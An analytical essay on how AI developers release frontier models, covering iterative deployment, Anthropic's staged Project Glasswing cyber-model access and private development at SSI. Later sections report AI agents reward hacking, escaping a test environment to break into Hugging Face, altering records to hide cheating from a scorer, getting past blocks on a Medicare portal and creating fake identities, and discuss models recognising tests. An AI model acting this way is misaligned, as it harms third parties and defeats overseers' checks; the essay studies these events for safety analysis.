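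Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, dispute this reasoning in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that using all the available chips for training does not remove the overhang, because the same chips can run large numbers of copies once training ends. They also argue that scarce hardware would not reliably limit an AI. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there may be huge efficiency gains to find. An AI smart enough to find them could run many more copies of itself on the chips it already had.

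This is the weakest of the four arguments. The effects of early release may even undermine it, since Mowshowitz considers a massive rise in AI spending one of the main effects of releasing ChatGPT.

### Altman's condition for changing course

Altman wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of harm were the empowering of malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an accelerating race. According to the 2025 statement, the company might instead test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed and keep the AI itself private. Mowshowitz wrote that iterative deployment can be excellent, but only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

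In 2026 OpenAI faced circumstances close to those Altman had described. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published that August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported. Two years earlier it had told the American government that it would not train or release a system at that level unless safeguards could reduce the risk to "Medium".

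On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model's release. The following month, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (2026). In late November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

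OpenAI slowed its training and tightened the terms of access, but it kept its policy of releasing each stronger system in turn. It is hard to judge whether this satisfies the condition Altman set in 2023, because he never said how large a shift in the balance would count and left OpenAI to decide when one had happened.

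## The case for widening access in steps, starting with defenders

A general release gives attackers and defenders a new capability on the same day. Someone who accepts the case for learning from use can still think that defenders should get a dangerous capability first. A developer can instead give the system first to those who can prepare for its misuse, such as the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems, then to a wider group of vetted users, and finally to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on a large scale in 2026 with a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

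### What the delay is for

Developers spend more each year to train the best models, but matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

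Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used this trend in 2025 to argue against trying to keep dangerous AI abilities away from everyone for good. A government can monitor the strongest systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but to permanently block one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it would have to watch more people with smaller computers every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors must suspect anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

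Toner concludes that permanent restriction would be oppressive and useless. She also thinks its opponents stop too early, because rejecting restriction doesn't remove the danger. She proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, the months before a new capability becomes widely available, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting capabilities, for example by testing how much current models help amateurs with biological weapons.

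Bernardi and colleagues describe what society might do with the time that staged release provides. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Staged release affects how the capability spreads. Adaptation addresses the later steps, once the capability has spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them or remedying the harm.

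The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that what the thief sells is worth less to the buyer. For attacks on infrastructure, the paper's suggestions include spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims.

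Most preparation for AI-enabled attacks requires no access to the model. A hospital can keep backups and practise working on paper without ever using the AI that an attacker might. The case for giving defenders the model itself is narrower, and it is strongest for software, because the model can help defenders find the same flaws it could help attackers find.

### Offence, defence and the basic condition

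In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when sharing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the developer can write a fix and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work. The balance depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, whether defenders can use it, and whether a good fix exists and will reach the people who need it. When the weakness lies in human habits or biology, a fix may be slow, partial or unavailable.

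Even for software, people disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts the views of Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who holds that openness helps defenders, and Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who thinks attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. Both may be right, because some defenders can adapt faster than others. A cloud company with hundreds of security engineers can put a new model to work within days, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

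Giving defenders the model first is meant to give them a head start over attackers. This protects users from a flaw only if defenders can find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have a model that can find the flaw too. If any one of those steps takes too long, doing the others quickly won't protect users in time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The launch page, *Project Glasswing*, describes a general-purpose model whose security skills came from its coding ability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix weaknesses in that software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software.

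Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to the model: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

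In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. It added that other companies would soon build equally capable models, and that if one were released without safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. The lack of safeguards was a reason to hold back Mythos Preview, while the prospect of similar models elsewhere was a reason to get defenders working quickly, even if Anthropic never released its own model to anyone.

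On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Industries such as power, water, health care and communications had been underrepresented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

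Anthropic widened access again in October, this time based on permitted use. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, which cover several Claude models including Mythos 5.1. The first allows defensive work such as analysing malware. The second adds authorised attacks that test a client's own systems. The third has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations that test safety systems. Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 tasks with one of these models, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first request. The first tier's safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks, and the second tier's blocked none.

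Anthropic now sells a general model, Claude Fable, alongside its restricted Mythos line. For part of June, however, the US government forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models altogether.

### Many flaws found, far fewer fixed

The partners found flaws quickly. After a month, most had each found hundreds that they or the model rated high or critical in severity ("serious", from here on), and together they had found more than 10,000. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws at partners between April and July, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic said this was probably an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey.

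Those October figures count verified flaws, not fixed ones. The best public evidence on fixes covers open-source software, and it is much less encouraging. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws. It had reported about 530 serious ones to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number. Security researchers conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overwhelmed. Several said they had no capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

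The first explanation no longer applies. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project from the start, using the public ledger in which Anthropic lists some of its findings. He published counts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and, two months later, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

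| Anthropic's open-source findings | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | More than 1,600 |

Garrity called the result a staggering failure. The headline ratio, 217 fixes for nearly 38,000 findings, makes it look worse than it is, because most of those findings are unchecked candidates. Maintainers have fixed about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,300 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. The ledger also misses some fixes. In September Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. But doubling the number of fixes would still leave a very large backlog, and the ledger gained only 15 fixes in eight weeks while almost 12,000 new candidates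 arrived.

Human checking is a large part of the problem. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates by hand. The company then launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

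Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, got 45 reports. He examined 34, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and rated six as minor. Claude seems to overrate severity more generally. Among the flaws that had both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had called 91.5 per cent serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity complains that the work of checking has shifted to the volunteers the project had promised to help.

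Companies that own their code have patched flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product Anthropic launched that spring, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. That is several times the number the ledger records for open-source projects in seven months. Anthropic attributed the difference to these customers being able to change their own software without going through a volunteer. If so, access to a scarce model was never the main constraint for open-source software, and funding maintainers might have improved security more than finding more flaws.

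In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. The evidence on the model's ability is against him. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models independently, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. His objection to the secrecy is stronger. Anthropic cannot publish details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, but when a scheme depends on withholding details, outsiders cannot tell whether it is failing or succeeding slowly.

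Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could credit Anthropic with finding, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that early discovery worked, because attackers have less use for a flaw that the software's owners have already fixed.

### How long the head start lasts

The buffer ends when attackers can get a comparable model with weak safeguards. That might be a hosted model from a careless company. GPT-5.5's jump in capability came in the same month as Mythos Preview, so the buffer depended on OpenAI's safeguards from the beginning. Most attempts to measure the buffer look at open-weight models, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

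The estimate most relevant to Glasswing comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of cyber ability in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier in July. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks testing particular skills, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considered the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to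 ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to that of a closed model released about four months earlier.

The gap in general ability is even narrower. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December for the best open-weight model and 177 days for the best American one. However, *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half.

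The time needed to fix a flaw is harder to estimate. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Getting the patch onto people's machines takes longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a fix first and that many fixes require taking a system offline. In October, Poireault's magazine reported a finding by Moody's, the credit-rating company, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

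A rough calculation assumes that a fix takes two weeks to write and uses Moody's three months as the time users need to install it, for a total of about 105 days. It also assumes that attackers will have a model comparable to Mythos Preview about 198 days after its launch, or six and a half months, the middle of Epoch's range. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the time a group of defenders has to find, confirm and report a flaw if users are to close it before attackers have a comparable model. The last column repeats the calculation on the assumption that GLM-5.3, released in August, was already comparable.

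| Group | Date of access or announcement | Days left, using Epoch's lag | Days left, if GLM-5.3 was comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April | 93 | About 25 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 37 | None: about 31 days short |
| Vetted teams in the October tiers | 6 October | None: 89 days short | None: already too late |

The launch partners had a useful head start, but the second group had a thin one at best. Widening access in steps protects defenders' head start but also uses it up, because each month spent deciding whom to admit leaves the next group less time to prepare. This estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that flaws can be checked and reported in the days that remain. In practice, thousands of open-source flaws have waited in Anthropic's queue for months.

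Sources disagree about which column is nearer the truth. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Epoch's index implies that GLM-5.3 had matched only the models that came just before Mythos Preview, since six to seven months before August is January or February. Anthropic has an interest in presenting a free competitor as dangerous, though if Fasano and colleagues are right, they are also admitting that a comparable model arrived within three months of the company forecasting that it would take 6 to 12 months.

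By Epoch's figures, the buffer ran out around 22 October. That same week, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, people began to talk of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, relays the view that this was when the cyber risks of AI started to become real. The matching dates are only suggestive, since defenders with good models also produce waves of disclosures. Lambert thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working.

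Publishing a security fix carries a risk of its own, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model reliably and cheaply worked out how to attack the unprotected versions. Axios reported that Mythos could do similar work within hours. Once attackers have such a model, the slow step of installing fixes becomes the most dangerous one, and the defenders who benefit are those whose software updates automatically.

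In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, dismisses the whole approach because open-weight models are advancing so quickly. He read a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. This is a good argument against indefinite restriction, which Toner also rejects, but a weaker one against a buffer. A browser used by 200 million people is safer for having fixed hundreds of flaws a few months early, whatever happens afterwards.

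Defenders may also get a new head start with each new model. When GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners still had access to a stronger model. Toner thinks using the best models to defend against weaker ones will work in some cases, as one part of a broader effort. But if fixes keep taking longer than the gap between models, defenders will begin each new head start with fixes left unfinished from the last one.

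### Large companies first

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, and they include several of the richest companies in the world. They got help securing their products before smaller competitors did, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the model through their cloud services. A small software company shut out of the preview might reasonably suspect that Anthropic chose partners for their importance as customers rather than their role as defenders.

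The reply is that the first organisations were chosen because they can protect the most people. Apple or the Linux Foundation can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses its software, so small firms benefit even without access of their own. Anthropic later added organisations whose failure could affect very many people, which fits this reasoning. But the reply covers only shared software. Businesses also have their own programs and settings, which no launch partner will inspect. Anthropic conceded in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. By then, about 200 organisations had been offered access, at most roughly one in a thousand of that number.

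Free credits help with the cost of the model, and donations help a little with the shortage of people. The $4 million for open-source security groups is 4% of the amount promised in credits. That proportion looks wrong now that checking and fixing have turned out to be the bottleneck.

### Leaks

Limiting early access to a small group can fail because of a single careless or disloyal member. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in twelve days. Bernardi and colleagues mention a faster case, Meta's Llama, which appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Meta was giving out the model itself, so each approved researcher was another person who could copy it.

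Glasswing partners send requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. An intruder who steals a partner's login can use the model until someone notices and closes the account. That could be long enough to do serious harm, but it would not end the head start for all defenders, as stolen weights would. Each widening of access still adds people with logins, which makes another unauthorised user more likely. This is a reason for security requirements like those Anthropic set in June, even though they take newcomers time to meet.

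### Dangers that no patch can fix

Software is the easiest case for giving defenders access first, because its makers can update many copies remotely. Human bodies can't be updated this way. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the defenders would be vaccine developers, health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order. Even if they got the model first, they would not finish their work in seven months. Toner's suggestions for biology include checking DNA orders, working on vaccines that each cover many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of these take years, so forecasting would have to provide the useful part of the buffer.

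Open-weight models already have weak safeguards in biology. The Next Web cites SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. In biology, a short buffer is therefore a stronger reason to start early than it is in software, but a weaker reason to hand out previews.

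Toner acknowledges several limits to her proposal. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats may also arrive together. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but have never faced machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about adaptation there, since they include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. But giving trusted partners early access does little to protect against a model that carries out attacks on its own.

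### When a preview adds little

For many models, a limited preview is hardly worth doing. If a new model is only slightly stronger than those already on sale, attackers gain little from it and defenders have little to prepare for. If the developer has also tested the model thoroughly and watches for misuse, and the model resists attempts to trick it, a small first group will probably find few problems that the developer would otherwise miss. Meanwhile, everyone outside the group has to wait for a better tool.

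In April 2026 neither condition held. AISI's tests showed an unusually large jump, and Anthropic said that it lacked adequate safeguards. The question is harder when models improve in a series of modest steps, because a developer that compares each model only with the last could cross a dangerous threshold without any single step looking large. Comparing each model with what defenders have fixed would reveal this, but it would require better records of fixes than the Glasswing ledger provides.

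Better safeguards have since weakened the case for keeping a model from the public entirely, but developers still need to sort users, because a request from someone defending a network often looks just like a request from someone attacking it. In Anthropic's October test, the safeguards that stopped every ordinary user would also have stopped an honest security team. With second-tier access, the same model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. A preview that began as a head start of a few months has thus become a lasting difference in what people may do with the same model, and Anthropic decides who qualifies for broader access.

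## The case for developing in private and releasing late

Even a limited preview puts a powerful model into other people's systems before its developer fully understands it. Some people in AI think a developer should stay out of the market until it has a system it knows to be safe. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on this idea in June 2024.

### One goal and one product

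The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence calls the company a "straight-shot" laboratory "with one goal and one product". It plans to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without selling anything before then. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

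Sutskever's argument for the plan is mainly about incentives. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. He also thought the plan stretched SSI's money further, because its rivals devote much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their researchers' time to product features. SSI had raised $3 billion in total, and Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

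Sutskever said he might change the plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build (he guessed 5 to 20 years) and because he had come to think that letting the world see powerful AI was very valuable.

A company that releases late can still develop quickly. In its statement, SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it doesn't say who would judge whether safety was ahead. Outsiders can't, because SSI had published no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), which gives a 40 per cent chance that the company will show the public nothing before 2029. Nvidia got a look at the secret research before it invested in July 2026, in a deal that SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)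 says will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

Outside money may also bring back the pressure the plan was meant to avoid. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* cited estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said a first model was imminent, but none appeared.

Sutskever's own picture of superintelligence poses a deeper difficulty for the straight shot. He imagines something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a very fast learner that would pick up each job after release through trial and error, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. After a year at work, such a system would differ from the one its developer had tested. The straight shot would therefore also depend on learning from use, but it would start with a far more powerful system than a staged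 release would.

### Why weak systems may teach little

The case for staying private is stronger if people learn less from early releases than supporters think. Altman wrote in a 2023 essay that deploying weaker systems would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get AI right. Nate Soares, who commented on a draft, doubted this because he expected sharp changes in what AI could do, no matter how often a company released it. He also pointed out that researchers can learn from existing systems by studying their inner workings, which they can do without releasing them to customers.

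The argument is that developers can correct only the faults they see, because they work by watching a model, noticing what goes wrong and training it to do otherwise. Some faults cannot appear until a model has a certain ability. A model that cannot find unknown weaknesses in software will never escape from a test environment through one, so years of use without incident do not show whether a successor that can find them would escape. Other faults may stay hidden because the model can tell when someone is observing it. Such a model could behave well, and look just like a safe one, until its behaviour had serious consequences. If the first serious failure of a very strong system is irreversible, its developer will have no chance to apply what it learned.

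A made-up example shows how much evidence a developer loses when a model recognises tests. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in one task in ten unless it recognises the task as a test. A tester who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe gives it 50 tasks and sees no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Its chance of passing all 50 | Odds that the model is safe |
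|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5% | 194 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 0.99⁵⁰, about 61% | 1.7 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The tester could recover the lost confidence in the middle case by running about 524 tasks instead of 50, but no number of tasks would be enough in the last case.

This part of the argument counts against private development at least as much as against early release. A developer that waits until its system is safe has to decide when it is safe. If the system can recognise tests, passing them is only weak evidence of safety, and the developer has to rely on what it can learn by examining the model's internals. To succeed, the late-release plan therefore needs the research into how models work that Soares suggests.

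In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Scott Alexander wrote that a safety researcher studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful for today. Researchers in 2023 could study how to stop a language model from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no such AGI existed. They had to hope that some of the lessons from language models would carry over.

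Alexander was reconstructing an argument for OpenAI's approach. If a month spent studying late, dangerous systems is worth more than a month spent on early, harmless ones, a careful company should move fast now, build a lead over careless rivals, and use that lead to slow down just before systems become dangerous. He was sceptical because leads had not lasted. Within months of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, small companies had released Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The plan also relied on companies becoming cautious just when their products became most valuable.

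Even if each chatbot was harmless, going fast also gave safety researchers less time to prepare for superintelligence. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for it from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought they had overreacted, but if the new date was right, researchers would have eight years instead of twenty.

Alexander wrote that real gradualism would mean releasing one system, waiting until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He was objecting to the short gaps between releases and did not conclude that companies should work in secret. A company could meet his objection by waiting longer between releases.

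### The reply that progress comes in steps

Defenders of early release answer that AI has improved through a long series of models, a view OpenAI adopted in 2025. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, a dangerous ability should first appear in a weak and unreliable form. The first model to try to escape a test environment would probably do it badly, giving the developer a warning before facing a model that could do it well.

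Sutskever's view of the technology gives him a reason to doubt this. He told Patel that current methods would keep improving for a while and "then peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build what would replace them. He suspects that giving an AI lasting values is hard because of the same weakness that makes current models much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. A new method that fixes this weakness may produce systems with different faults from earlier chatbots, and many small steps with the old method would then be poor preparation for the new one. SSI is betting that such a method exists, so its plan is more consistent than the same plan would be at a company improving the same kind of model as everyone else.

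For models built with current methods, the events of 2026 provide some direct evidence.

### Faults that carried over

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings of OpenAI's investigation and an independent one by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

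The underlying fault was reward hacking, an old problem in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. The flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in 2025 was a milder, related fault, since the model had learned to win users' approval instead of helping them. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that new ones still get through as training tasks grow more complex and models more capable. Fixing particular cases did not stop the general fault from carrying over from one generation of models to the next.

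The scale was new. METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent of all tasks. OpenAI had also let some of the models reason for far longer than its commercial products allow. Customers using the public product could not have created the same conditions, which supports the claim that some faults appear only above a threshold.

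But the behaviour had appeared in milder forms first, as those who expect progress in steps would predict. OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI didn't act on these warnings in time. The main driver of the attack was a research model that OpenAI kept private, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on public sale, also took part.

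The agents also altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scorer. This shows that current models will deceive a checker when it benefits them. It is weaker evidence that a model could behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, because these agents left written reasoning that investigators could read afterwards.

### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

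The main objection to private development is that it hides risk without removing it. For example, OpenAI (2026) said that the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only and "was never intended for public release". Never releasing a model is the most cautious release policy, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

Fortune (2026) traced the breach to internal testing on 7 May, two months before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

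| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI is testing an unreleased model on tasks that should be impossible within the rules |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide not to stop the test |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
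| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring. Tom's Hardware reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and had shown no interest in anything a human thief could sell.

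OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on the models to measure their full capabilities. Developers have good reason to test this way, but it means a model can be more dangerous during private testing than after release.

The dates also show how little a careful release can cover. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the American government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The public launch followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The main attack on Hugging Face had begun the day before, with GPT-5.6 Sol taking part, and copies of the model were already loose on the internet before the staged release was complete.

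A defender of private development could blame poor containment at a company in a hurry. A laboratory with no product to launch might well have stopped the test on 27 June. That is plausible, but SSI publishes nothing about its containment, so outsiders cannot check whether it is better.

Private development can also speed up AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company can get this benefit from a model it never sells. If each model used internally helps to build a stronger one, the gap widens between what the company has and what the public knows about. When the company does release a system, society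 may face the sudden jump that early release was supposed to prevent.

### How long outsiders waited to hear

Hugging Face discovered its intruder itself, but Australia's government learned of one only when OpenAI reported it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered restricted parts of a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files.

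The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed at that stage to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records. But OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, only on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026), 84 days after the intrusion.

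The public learned of the breach about two weeks later, when Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected and that Albanese had complained to Altman about the late disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) found evidence in officials' emails and texts that the government was responsible for some of the delay.

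Axios reported in August that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, had admitted in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

Outside testers can have the same problem. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. The institute said some agents directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people. Giving independent testers early access is still a good way to check a developer's claims, but the testers need strong containment too.

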